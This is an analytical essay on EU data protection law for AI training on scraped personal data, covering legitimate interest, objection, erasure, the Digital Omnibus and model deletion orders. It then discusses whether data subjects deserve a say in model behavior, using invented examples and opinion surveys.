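A developer needs a legal ground for using personal data at all. Consent is the best-known ground, but a scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it collects and can't ask them. The EDPB also rejects the idea that people consent by posting in public, or that a website consents for them by failing to block crawlers. Developers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows them to use personal data without asking if they pass a test with three steps:

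1. The developer has a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a conversational assistant or detecting fraud.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the developer's interest.

The third step, the balancing test, covers how private the data is, whether people could reasonably expect this use, and how hard it will be for them to exercise their rights later. According to PPC Land, the draft guidelines also include the risks that people might stop writing freely if they feel watched and that someone will use the model to identify an anonymous speaker. Expectations depend partly on the website. People can expect scraping if a site is open to everyone and warns users that others may scrape their posts, but not if it blocks crawlers and forbids AI training.

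The company behind Fjell, the invented model for patients' paperwork, would pass the first step easily. For the second, it would have to explain why it needs 4 million real posts when made-up letters, or real posts with towns, jobs and relatives removed, might do. The third step would be harder still, because the posts are about illness and people used handles to avoid being recognized. If the forums had forbidden scraping, the company would probably fail this step.

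Safeguards can tip the balance in favor of a developer that would otherwise fail. The draft guidelines suggest leaving out sensitive sources, letting people opt out, and limiting what the model memorizes and repeats. Privacy World argues that output filters shouldn't count, because they hide the data without removing it from the model's weights. This is a fair criticism if the developer publishes the weights, or if the concern is the data's influence on the model. But a filter that reliably stopped strangers from getting Hanne's diagnosis would protect her from the harm she probably fears most, so it seems reasonable to give the filter some credit, and how much should depend on how well it performs in tests.

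The GDPR generally prohibits using health data, so a developer needs an exception as well as a legitimate interest. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might apply to what Hanne wrote about her own epilepsy, but not to what she wrote about her brother's. For sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A developer could rely on similar reasoning if the collection was incidental and hard to detect in advance. It would also need to have tried to keep such data out, deleted what it found and tested whether the model revealed any. Fjell's developer couldn't rely on this reasoning because it deliberately collected patients' posts.

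Privacy World doubts that the comparison holds even for accidental collection. The court could be flexible with search engines because they can remove a result about one person, and anyone can check that it is gone. A developer can't do the same with a model's weights. The draft guidelines concede that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, which makes it more important that they exclude sensitive sites before training.

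### The Cologne court and Meta

In 2025, a German court applied the test to Meta's announced plan to train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, starting May 27. The consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on May 23.

The court accepted that training an AI model was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no less intrusive method that would work equally well. In weighing the interests, the court counted in Meta's favor that search engines could already find the posts and that the training data wouldn't contain direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Meta had also told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private. Based on the search-engine ruling, the court reasoned that the ban on processing sensitive information about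 third parties took effect only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove that information.

The decision came in urgent proceedings, where courts examine a case less fully, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also depends on facts missing from Hanne's case. Meta could notify its users in their own accounts and give them a form for objecting, but a company that scrapes a patients' forum can't do either. The ruling is least convincing for people like her brother. He would have to ask a company that had no reason to contact him to remove a sentence he has never seen.

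### Objecting

When a developer relies on legitimate interest, people can object to the use of their data for reasons connected with their particular situation. The developer must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh those reasons. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) lists compromising photographs and things a person wrote online as a minor among such reasons. Hanne could say that her post reveals an illness and that people in her town could recognize her.

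Before training, the developer can honor the objection by removing the post from its files. CNIL also recommends a list where people can name the sites and accounts they use, so that they can object before the developer collects anything. This creates a small privacy problem, because Hanne would have to tell an AI company that she is "busmor" to keep it from learning what busmor wrote. Each list also covers only one developer.

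CNIL says that after training, the balance depends in particular on how likely the model is to reveal the data and how much harm that could do. Hanne's illness is sensitive, but the developer could point to the experiments, which suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce a post that appears only twice. Someone who objects only because they don't want their writing to shape the model's behavior would probably have an even weaker case. The right to object therefore mainly protects against exposure, and CNIL gives little sign that influence alone would be enough for an objection to succeed.

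### Access, and people the developer can't identify

A person can ask a developer for a copy of their data and ask where it came from and who received it. For scraped data, CNIL says the developer has to keep the page addresses so that it can answer, although listing them in the public notice is optional. If the system worked, Hanne would learn that the developer had her post and also a copy from another site, which she may not have known about. She could then write to that site too.

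When someone asks about their data, a developer can often reply that it doesn't know which records are theirs. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to keep or collect extra information just to answer their requests. For example, a developer that blurred the faces in its photographs doesn't have to keep the originals so that people can find themselves. It must still show that it can't identify the person asking and, where possible, tell them so.

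The person can then supply the missing information in any form that helps. Hanne could send her handle or, if the developer had deleted all the handles, a distinctive sentence from her post for it to search for. CNIL recommends that developers say in advance what kind of information would help. But this works only for people who know what they are looking for. Hanne's brother has no username or text to send, and a search for his name would find nothing, because Hanne wrote only "my brother".

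If the model itself is subject to the GDPR, CNIL recommends that developers of generative models prepare a set of questions to find out what a model has memorized about someone. If the developer finds something, it has to confirm this to the person and should give them examples of the output. If the developer finds nothing but can't rule out memorization, CNIL recommends telling the person that memorization is "not impossible". This is honest, but Hanne couldn't do much with it. The Hubble experiments showed that a model can reveal a fact in response to one kind of prompt and not another, so the developer's reply would depend heavily on which questions it tried.

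### Correction

Correcting a training file is fairly simple. If someone has labeled Hanne's photograph with the wrong name, she can ask the developer to change the label. In its draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB recommends preventing such errors by using reliable sources, recording when the data was collected and checking samples of it.

False statements by a model are harder to remedy. CNIL says that an answer about an identifiable person can be personal data even if it is completely wrong, so ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would count. But there may be no false record to correct, so the practical remedy may be to filter the answer.

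CNIL also divides responsibility according to where an answer came from. The developer is responsible for what comes from the model's "memory". If the model infers something from personal data that a user typed in, the user is responsible. A colleague who pastes in Hanne's letter and asks what illness she has would be responsible for the answer. Holmen's case falls between the two, since he typed in little more than his name and the model seems to have made up a murder. A rule based on memory could leave nobody clearly responsible for inventions like this one.

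### Erasure

People can demand erasure in several situations, for example after a successful objection or when a developer had no right to use their sensitive data. The developer then has to delete the records from its training files and inform everyone it gave the data to, unless informing them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends keeping a log of who downloads a dataset and requiring them by contract to pass on deletions. A developer that put a dataset on the open web without such a log may not know who has it.

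CNIL recommends retraining a model that contains personal data without the deleted records, unless this would be disproportionate to the developer's rights, especially its freedom to run a business. The decision depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and what would happen if the model revealed it. Developers may combine many requests and retrain periodically, but they must give users the updated version. Developers normally have a month to respond to a request, or three if the requests are complex or numerous.

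Those deadlines are realistic for Fjell, whose developer can repeat a short fine-tuning stage. Retraining one of the largest models from scratch would cost so much that a regulator applying CNIL's test would probably not demand it for Hanne. She might get a filter on the current model and have her post deleted from the training files, which would protect her in the next model trained from scratch. Unlearning could eventually offer more, but it isn't yet reliable.

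On erasure, CNIL advises developers to leave people time to exercise their rights before training begins, much as it does on notice. Privacy World concludes from the EDPB's draft guidelines that compliance now depends more on documenting one's efforts than on showing that people are less affected. That is a little harsh, since excluding a patients' forum does reduce the effect on its members. But it describes the position after training quite well, because a developer can document every step it took and still be unable to remove anyone from its model. The guidelines may change, since the EDPB took comments until October 30, 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith, in its summary *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), didn't expect a final version before the end of the year.

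### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add Article 88c to the GDPR, on when developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. In a joint opinion of February 2026, summarized in the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the article but asked for clearer conditions if lawmakers kept it.

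The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected the article in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They restored it as Article 88bis in the position announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table compares the proposals with current law, drawing on a Council of the EU paper about the Commission's text and on accounts of the October position in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

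| | Present law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI training | Legitimate interest, if the developer passes the three-step test; the GDPR doesn't mention AI | A new article on when AI developers can rely on legitimate interest | A new article saying that they can rely on it, with the balancing test kept |
| Objecting | For reasons connected with the person's situation | Without conditions | As in the present law, but whatever legal ground the developer uses |
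| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Narrower; data isn't necessarily personal for everyone just because someone could identify the person | Unchanged, but pseudonymized data isn't personal for a third party who can't identify the person |

The Council would also allow sensitive data in training sets if it is there only incidentally and as a residue. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception could cover Hanne's post in a scrape of the whole web, but not in a collection of patients' forums.

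The main argument for the new article is legal certainty. EAIF (2026), an industry group, says uncertainty about legitimate interest is one reason European companies have chosen to train their models outside the EU, which has not benefited the people in the data. It stresses that the balancing test and the right to object remain. Ministers also expect the package to cut compliance costs and make European companies more competitive.

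noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including decades-old posts and data about people who were never their customers, because the law would assume that their interest in AI comes first. It says the safeguards in the text add nothing, since the GDPR already contains them. It also expects the biggest benefits to go to American companies that have collected the most data.

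The main dispute is whether the law would assume this. Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring developers to balance their interests against people's rights, because that is part of the legitimate interest test. noyb's description goes further. But naming AI training in the law would settle the first step of the test in advance, and a court might then be less willing to find against a developer on the other two. EAIF and noyb also disagree about the safeguards, which EAIF says the new article reinforces. But EAIF was writing in March about the Commission's version, which included an unconditional right to object, and noyb was writing about the Council's, which doesn't. For Hanne, the most noticeable difference is that she would still have to give a reason for objecting under the Council's version, but not under the Commission's.

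Another objection, associated with the legal scholar Douwe Korff, concerns attempts to revive the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The Council left the wording unchanged, but Cornelißen notes that the new rule on pseudonymized data brings back part of the Commission's change. A developer that buys forum posts without the usernames could argue that it can't identify the writers and so owes them nothing. The re-identification experiments suggest that this argument would often be wrong for posts as detailed as Hanne's, but a regulator would have to prove that.

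None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters. According to Rudl, the European Parliament plans to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides can negotiate. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzes. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the parliamentary camps were still far from agreement in October. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, says that a split within the largest political group has interrupted Parliament's talks, so the February date may slip.

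### Supervision before a product is launched

Regulators can protect people who never make a request. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has the most influence over large AI companies, because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss products with the commission before launching them in Europe, when changes are still easy to make. These talks are separate from formal investigations, and the number of talks about AI increased significantly over the period.

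Such talks changed Meta's training plan. Meta postponed it in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and went ahead about a year later with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The Cologne court then counted the notices and the chance to object in Meta's favor, so the supervision that made it easier for people to refuse also helped make the training lawful.

The results announced on December 4, 2026 go further. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that AI agents could read once users connected the agents to their email or messaging accounts. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to do so. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on users and the people who write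 to them. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data, such as health records, but talks on this continue.

Suppose Hanne had emailed her manager about her epilepsy, and the manager had connected an agent to the mailbox. She wouldn't have known about the agent, so she couldn't have objected to it. The companies' commitment would protect her anyway, which none of the individual rights could do. The commitment would also keep the email from influencing the model.

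The regulator didn't name the companies or publish the terms of their commitments, so outsiders can't check whether the companies keep them. It says it will monitor the companies and take further action if necessary. It also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training and encourages them to read the companies' policies, which largely leaves people to protect their own data, other than private messages.

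### Deleting a whole model

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model it built with data it shouldn't have used. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists this among the measures European authorities can take, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has most of the experience with such orders.

Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It also had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, which it had kept despite promising to delete them. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In a 2023 case, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the customer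 images it had collected for its face recognition system and the models it had built from them.

The legal scholar Tiffany Li gave a reason for such orders in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022). Training data leaves a lasting imprint on a model, which Li calls an "algorithmic shadow," so a company that deletes the data but keeps the model keeps what it gained from the data. This argument is persuasive for Everalbum, because the company had made its face recognition product from people's photos and, without the order, could have kept selling the results of its broken promise.

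Ever's users together probably affected the company's models considerably, but Hanne's single post probably has very little effect on a large language model. The argument from the algorithmic shadow is therefore stronger for the forum than for her alone. The argument also depends on influence being a wrong in itself, and European rules on objection and erasure mostly don't treat it as one.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deleting a model can be a grossly disproportionate punishment. The company must delete the whole model however little the unlawful data contributed to it. Suppose Fjell cost €10 million to build and an unlawfully scraped forum supplied 1% of its training data. Deleting it would cost the company €10 million, just as it would if all the data had been unlawful. Patients who rely on Fjell would also lose it. Wilf-Townsend would keep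 the remedy but have courts and agencies consider whether the company knew it was doing wrong, which side would suffer more, and whether a narrower order would be enough.

A narrower order would often be possible for Fjell. If the only unlawful data was the 2,000 letters, its developer could repeat the fine-tuning without them. If the unlawful data was in the pre-training set, either the developer would have to start again or some of the data's influence would remain. A fine would cost less than starting again, but a rich company might treat it as the price of the data. The threat of losing the model gives developers a much stronger reason to check their sources before training, and that threat matters more when the people in the data are unlikely to find out and complain.

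Deleting the model ends the exposure and influence that come from the company's own copies, but not from copies others have downloaded. The next model may still treat people with epilepsy the same way, because it could learn the same patterns from lawfully collected text.

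## Does a link to the model give a person a claim on its behavior?

The GDPR lets Hanne ask a developer to delete her post. But she doesn't gain a right to influence how the developer's model treats job applicants with epilepsy just because it was trained on her post. Whether she should have a say is a moral question, and people have argued for such a say on four grounds: the model can reveal information about a person, its developer built it from people's work, its behavior affects their lives, and companies use data about some people to judge others.

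These arguments support claims of different strengths. The weakest is a claim to information, which obliges the developer to tell people how it uses their data and how the model treats them. A claim to a remedy obliges the developer to stop, correct or make up for a particular wrong. A claim to consultation obliges the developer to let people give their views before it makes a decision, weigh those views and explain its choice. The strongest is a claim to decide, through a vote or a veto that binds the developer.

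### Ingrid and Jonas

Two more invented people, both with epilepsy, help separate the arguments. Ingrid, a retired nurse, wrote 400 posts on a patients' forum about medicines, seizures and driving bans. All 400 are in the training data of Fjell, the invented model that helps patients with paperwork. Fjell never mentions Ingrid, even when someone asks about her by name.

Jonas is 26 and isn't in the training data, because neither he nor anyone else has posted anything about him. Fjell's developer has begun selling the model to employers for sorting job applications, and Jonas applies for a control room job at a bus company that uses it. He mentions in his application that he stopped driving for a year and would prefer not to work nights. Fjell infers that he probably has epilepsy and ranks him near the bottom, and he never hears from the company.

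### Exposure

1. If a company's product reveals private facts about someone or spreads damaging falsehoods about them, that person has a claim against the company.
2. A language model can do both.
3. So people whom a model can expose have a claim on what it writes about them.

Few people would deny the first premise, and it doesn't mention training data. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about the murder story would be just as strong if OpenAI had never had any text about him. The argument therefore covers Jonas too. Being correct doesn't make the inference about him more acceptable, because he had chosen not to tell the company. He may have to complain to the bus company first, since CNIL holds users responsible for what a model infers from personal data they supply. But the developer sold Fjell for sorting applications and could have tried to stop it from inferring illnesses, so it seems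 fair to hold both responsible.

This argument gives Ingrid little support because she currently has no output to complain about. She does have a reason to want further tests, since they might show that Fjell can reveal something about her.

The claim covers only outputs about the person who makes it. Holmen can demand that ChatGPT stop describing him as a murderer, but that gives him no say in how it writes poems or in its answers to other people about epilepsy. A defender of a broader claim can reply that what a model writes about one person depends on choices that apply to everyone. The developer decides how far the model may guess about a name it has little information on, and whether it may infer illnesses. Correcting one answer for Holmen does not help the next private citizen the model writes a false story about, and nobody can tell in advance who that will be.

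This reply succeeds, but it extends the claim only to the rules on what a model may assert about people. Everyone has an interest in those rules, whether or not they are in the training data.

### Contribution

1. Fjell is useful because of what Ingrid and thousands of other patients wrote.
2. People whose work makes a product useful deserve a share of its benefits or a say in how it works.
3. So the patients deserve a share of Fjell's benefits or a say in how it works.

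Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, ask how far training on public data creates such obligations. They treat the text and images that people share online as a commons, a resource that many people maintain together. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users both contribute to it, and OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to select training text for its GPT models. Much of a model's value comes from this commons, but the companies that build it may keep most of the profit. Their models may also damage the commons, because people who can ask a model have less reason to visit the original sites or write for them. If patients take their questions to Fjell, the forum may lose the members who used to answer them.

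One objection is that each contribution is tiny. The evidence on influence suggests that removing one person's posts would barely change most models. Suppose Fjell makes a profit of €2 million a year, and the developer divides half of it equally among the 4 million forum posts in the training data. That comes to 25 cents a post, so Ingrid gets €100 a year and Hanne, who wrote a post and two replies, gets 75 cents. Dividing votes the same way would give each of them almost no power.

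But if the developer owed each patient only for the difference that their own posts made, it would owe the whole group almost nothing, even though it couldn't have done without the group's posts. Similarly, one ballot hardly ever changes the result of an election, but that doesn't mean the voters had no part in it.

The patients' contributions matter jointly, so whatever the developer owes for them, it owes mainly to the group. Several of Huang and Siddarth's proposals take this form, such as having companies give high-quality data back to the commons and pay into joint funds for organizations that monitor and audit models. For fine-tuning data, they suggest that the people or communities who provide it could share in ownership. That would suit the 2,000 patients whose letters the developer used to fine-tune Fjell, because there are few of them, the developer can find them, and their data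 probably had a clearer effect than most.

Contributing to something also doesn't usually give someone control over it. A bricklayer has no say in who lives in the house, and a nurse who trains students can't direct how they later practise. But the bricklayer agreed to the job and was paid, while Ingrid never agreed to the training and received nothing from Fjell's developer. She also wrote to help patients, not employers. These are good reasons to ask people like her first, or to pay them or their forum, but not obviously reasons to put them in charge of the model.

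The philosopher Laura Valentini argues that people who contribute to a cooperative arrangement should have a say in changing it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, summarize her argument in their introduction to a volume of essays on who should have a say in collective decisions. Valentini couldn't vote in the Brexit referendum because she wasn't a British citizen, but she argues that she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. Ingrid, however, helps sustain the forum, and she may never have used Fjell or agreed to support it. Valentini's reasoning therefore supports giving Ingrid a say in whether the forum licenses its posts to a developer more strongly than a say in how Fjell behaves.

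In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) examined trusts and cooperatives run by artists. They found that contributors could consent to training but had little say over the resulting model, including who could adapt it or pass it on. Perry and colleagues think contributors should have this say, but their proposal is for communities that share a body of work and could design a model together. Fjell's developer got its 4 million posts in a very different way.

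The contribution argument applies well to Ingrid but not at all to Jonas. It also leaves out people like Hanne's brother, who appears in the training data but wrote none of it.

### Affected interests

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their important interests.
2. A developer's decisions about a model's behavior affect many people's important interests.
3. So those people should have a say in the decisions.

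Stakeholder theory applies this idea to companies. Freeman's wide definition includes anyone a company affects, which is too many people for managers to attend to equally. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) identify stakeholders by their power, legitimacy and urgency, and use combinations of these attributes to predict how much a stakeholder will matter to managers. Jonas's claim is urgent, because the bus company will soon fill the job, and most people would call it legitimate, but he has no power over Fjell's developer. Ingrid has neither power nor an urgent claim. The bus company has power because it pays for Fjell.

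This may explain why the developer listens to the bus company, but it doesn't show whether the developer should listen to Jonas. *Stakeholder Salience Revisited* (2011) argues that urgency doesn't help identify stakeholders and that the moral legitimacy of their claim matters most, which leaves open what makes a claim legitimate.

Some democratic theorists answer with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace it to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw how widely it could extend participation. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results affected them so much.

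In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Robert Goodin accepts much of what troubled Dahl. He argues that it made sense for neighbors to govern themselves together because their dealings were usually frequent, wide-ranging, deep and fairly certain to occur. If people now have such dealings with others far away, those others should have a vote for the same reasons. Goodin is writing about governments, but most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's volume also apply the principle to companies and other private organizations.

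For a popular AI model, the all-affected principle seems to include nearly everyone. Goodin argued in 2007 that it has to cover everyone whom a decision might possibly affect, because whom it actually affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who has a vote. For example, Fjell affects job applicants only if its developer decides to sell it to employers. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends against this argument a narrower version, covering only people whom the decision actually affects. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that a complete version must also settle whether all interests count or only especially significant ones.

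The most sensible way to narrow the principle is to consider how much people have at stake. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits it to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Getting a job plausibly involves such an interest, but disliking a model's prose style doesn't. Influence can also vary with the stake. Fung and Gray give the example of a parent-teacher association, which normally admits a school's parents and teachers but not the rest of the neighborhood. By Goodin's measures, Jonas's dealings with Fjell are deep, though infrequent and narrow. Goodin notes that a single unlikely encounter, such as one with an oncologist, can matter more than many routine ones.

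Narrowing the principle this way doesn't help Ingrid. Fjell's behavior affects her about as much as it affects a retired person with epilepsy who has never posted anything. She may hate the thought of employers using advice she wrote for patients, but that complaint is about her contribution rather than Fjell's effect on her. The affected-interests argument therefore gives training-data subjects no special claim.

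Even a large stake doesn't always call for a vote. Goodin treats whether to vote on a matter as a separate question. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) criticizes the idea that democracy must enfranchise everyone whose interests are affected, and proposes asking instead what a group may permissibly do. Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, warns that minorities may lack the votes to defend themselves. Few people have epilepsy, so Jonas could easily lose a vote among everyone Fjell affects, and a firm ban on inferring illnesses from job applications would protect him better.

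The principle can still serve as what Fung and Gray call a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and they can't influence it, that is a reason to investigate, even if another principle turns out to explain the problem better. In Jonas's case, the better explanation is probably discrimination. But a developer that never hears from people like him may not notice that it needs a ban, so it has good reason to consult them.

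### Data about one person, used on another

The arguments so far treat Ingrid and Jonas separately. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that the law should pay much more attention to the relation between such people:

1. Companies collect data mainly to learn about groups, and then act on anyone who shares a group's features.
2. Rights for the individuals in the data don't protect the others.
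3. So the people in the data and the people it affects should govern its use together.

Viljoen imagines a company that sells tattoo recognition to the police. Adam, who regrets having been in a gang, posts photos of his tattoo on a site for enthusiasts and labels it a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its system on the photos, and the police use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Paying Adam for his photos wouldn't help Ben. Giving Adam the right to refuse wouldn't help either, because he approves of the use. Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company vertical and his relation to Ben, and to everyone else with the tattoo, horizontal. Privacy law concentrates on vertical relations.

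Ingrid is in Adam's position and Jonas is in Ben's, except that Ingrid never meant her posts to be used this way. If she objected and the developer retrained Fjell without her 400 posts, the new version would probably rank Jonas just as low, because the other members' posts contain the same patterns.

Refusing to share data can also hurt other people. In another of Viljoen's examples, a public water authority in a drought-prone area collects data on every household's water use to distribute water fairly as supplies shrink. Some residents object to the intrusion. If too many withhold their data, the authority's plans become less accurate for everyone, and the poorest and driest districts suffer most. A private company could collect the same data to raise prices at busy times or sell insights to insurers.

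Rules based on individual consent treat the authority and the company alike. For Viljoen, the important difference is that residents can use democratic institutions to influence what the authority does with the data. If those institutions represent everyone's interests properly, the authority may even be justified in making collection mandatory. A drawback of this theory is that Ingrid could lose the right to keep her posts out of Fjell if a public body decided that Fjell was valuable enough.

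Collective control also requires someone to speak for the group. The group might be the forum's members, everyone in Norway with epilepsy, or everyone who applies for a job through Fjell, and these people have conflicting interests. Patients who use Fjell for their paperwork may want it to learn as much as possible about epilepsy, while applicants would prefer an employer's version to ignore the subject. A patients' association can speak for its members, but Jonas may not be one, since he may have told nobody about his illness.

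Viljoen acknowledges that identifying the relevant public is one of the core questions, and it is a difficult one. For example, Viljoen points out that proposals for private data trusts, which usually pool people's rights over their data, often provide only for the people in the data. A trust set up by the forum would represent Ingrid but not Jonas.

A partial solution is to choose representatives to suit each decision. Patients could advise on Fjell's medical letters, and job applicants with long-term illnesses could advise on its use in hiring. They would represent others imperfectly, as unions and parliaments do, but without them the developer would decide alone. Imperfect representation is a more serious problem if the representatives have binding powers, so the case for limiting them to advice is stronger when it is less certain that they speak for the people concerned.

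### Citizens and users already have a voice

Voting and switching products may not give these people enough say. As citizens they elect lawmakers who can regulate AI, but Jonas can't switch to a different product the way a user could, because Fjell's customer is the bus company. He can't avoid the model without giving up on the job, and he can't bargain over it either. Fung and Gray summarize an argument by Thomas Christiano that the side with more at stake usually has less bargaining power, and Jonas needs a job more than the company needs him.

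His vote as a citizen gives him more influence, since Norway's parliament could ban such inferences. But Norwegians don't elect the European Parliament, which is considering changes to the privacy law that Norway also applies. They don't elect the US Congress either, although many of the largest developers are American.

Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss a similar problem with charitable foundations in Fung and Gray's volume. In a just society, a foundation could tell the people it helps that they already had a say when they voted on how the state regulates foundations. In reality, many of these people have no such vote. The Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. AIDS deaths fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics say the foundation's higher pay drew health workers away from basic care, and the people who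 suffered had little chance to influence its decisions.

Legislation is also too general to settle much of a model's everyday behavior. Huang and Siddarth note that small teams generally choose content filters and other design features with little outside participation. A parliament can forbid Fjell from guessing at applicants' illnesses, but it won't debate how the model should word a letter about seizures. The objection is therefore stronger for broad rules that a legislature can set and enforce than for the many smaller choices that developers make themselves.

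### Conflicts with safety and users' interests

Giving data subjects a say in a model's behavior could also make the model less safe or less useful. The forum's members, tired of stigma, might ask the developer to make Fjell write less about the dangers of seizures, but a parent whose child is having a first seizure needs that information. A convicted fraudster might want a model to withhold his conviction from people about to invest with him. If everyone who wrote one of the 4 million posts had a veto, the developer could hardly change anything.

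Jonas's case would be harder if he had applied to drive a bus. A seizure at the wheel could kill people, so the company would have a good reason to find out about his health. But it could ask him directly or require a medical examination, which would be fairer and more reliable than a guess based on his application.

These conflicts are a much stronger argument against vetoes than against consultation, because a developer can listen to patients and still put an emergency warning first. Jennifer Rubenstein, also in Fung and Gray's volume, explores the reverse of the all-affected principle, that people unaffected by a decision shouldn't influence it. By that standard, Ingrid isn't entitled to a vote on emergency advice for other people's children just because she wrote some of the training data. Her experience as a nurse might still be a good reason to consult her.

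### From information to decision

| Argument | Does it cover Ingrid? | Does it cover Jonas? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Only if Fjell could reveal something about her | Yes | Remedy |
| Contribution | Yes, together with the other writers | No | Information and a joint remedy, such as payment to the forum |
| Affected interests | No more than similar people outside the data | Yes | Consultation |
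| Relations between people | Yes | Yes | Consultation, or decision by a body that represents both |

Exposure supports a remedy because it wrongs a particular person in a specific way. When the facts are private, that person's claim comes close to a power to decide whether the model may reveal them. If Fjell could reveal Hanne's diagnosis to strangers, she should normally be able to forbid it.

The forum's writers may not know that the developer used their posts, and they need that information before they can ask for anything else. A joint payment would compensate them for the developer's use of their work without asking. People who knowingly provide fine-tuning data are in a better position because they can refuse to take part unless they get a say in how the model is later used.

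Developers should consult people who have a great deal at stake, but they can't consult everyone their models affect. Fung and Gray describe a weaker form of influence that would suit people with less at stake. Under it, decision-makers have a duty to review how their choices affect people, even if those people take no part in the decisions.

The relational argument is the best one for binding power over how a model treats a whole group. An elected legislature already has such power and can use it for both Ingrid and Jonas, for example by banning guesses about applicants' illnesses in hiring. A smaller panel of patients and job applicants should only advise until it has shown whom it represents.

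Jonas can't pursue any of these claims unless he knows that Fjell ranked him, so he needs information at least as much as Ingrid does, although none of his data trained the model. The bus company can inform him more easily than the developer can, because it has his application and address.

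## Surveys and trials of giving data subjects a say

Developers have rarely asked people like Hanne what they think about training models on their posts. In polls, most respondents dislike the idea. A few projects have given people some influence over what happens to their data or how a model behaves.

### What people tell pollsters

noyb (2025) had the Gallup Institute question 1,000 Meta users in Germany about the company's AI training. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025) reports a telephone survey from February and March 2025. OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey (ACAPS) 2026* (2026) comes from Australia's privacy regulator. Its fieldwork took place in March 2026 with a nationally representative sample, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland (2026).

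| People questioned | Sponsor | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Meta users in Germany | Privacy campaigners | Whether they want Meta to train AI on their data | 7% do |
| 1,500 Canadians aged 16 and over | National privacy regulator | Concern about AI training on their personal information | 88% at least somewhat concerned, 42% extremely concerned |
| 1,504 Australian adults | National privacy regulator | Training AI on information from a service after the service has ended | 71% find it unacceptable |
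| The same Australians | National privacy regulator | Training AI models and products, such as chatbots, on personal information | 93% find it unfair or unreasonable |

noyb wanted the German figures to show that users couldn't reasonably have expected the training. Of those questioned, 27% had never heard of Meta's plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. This is useful evidence that notices fail, although some people may have read one and forgotten it.

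The 7% is harder to interpret. It counts people who want Meta to use their data, so it leaves out anyone who doesn't care either way, and they might not object. noyb also estimates that about 68 million people in the EU never heard of the change. It gets there by applying the German result to all 274 million of Meta's EU users, though awareness may be quite different in Portugal or Poland. (27% of 274 million is actually 74 million.)

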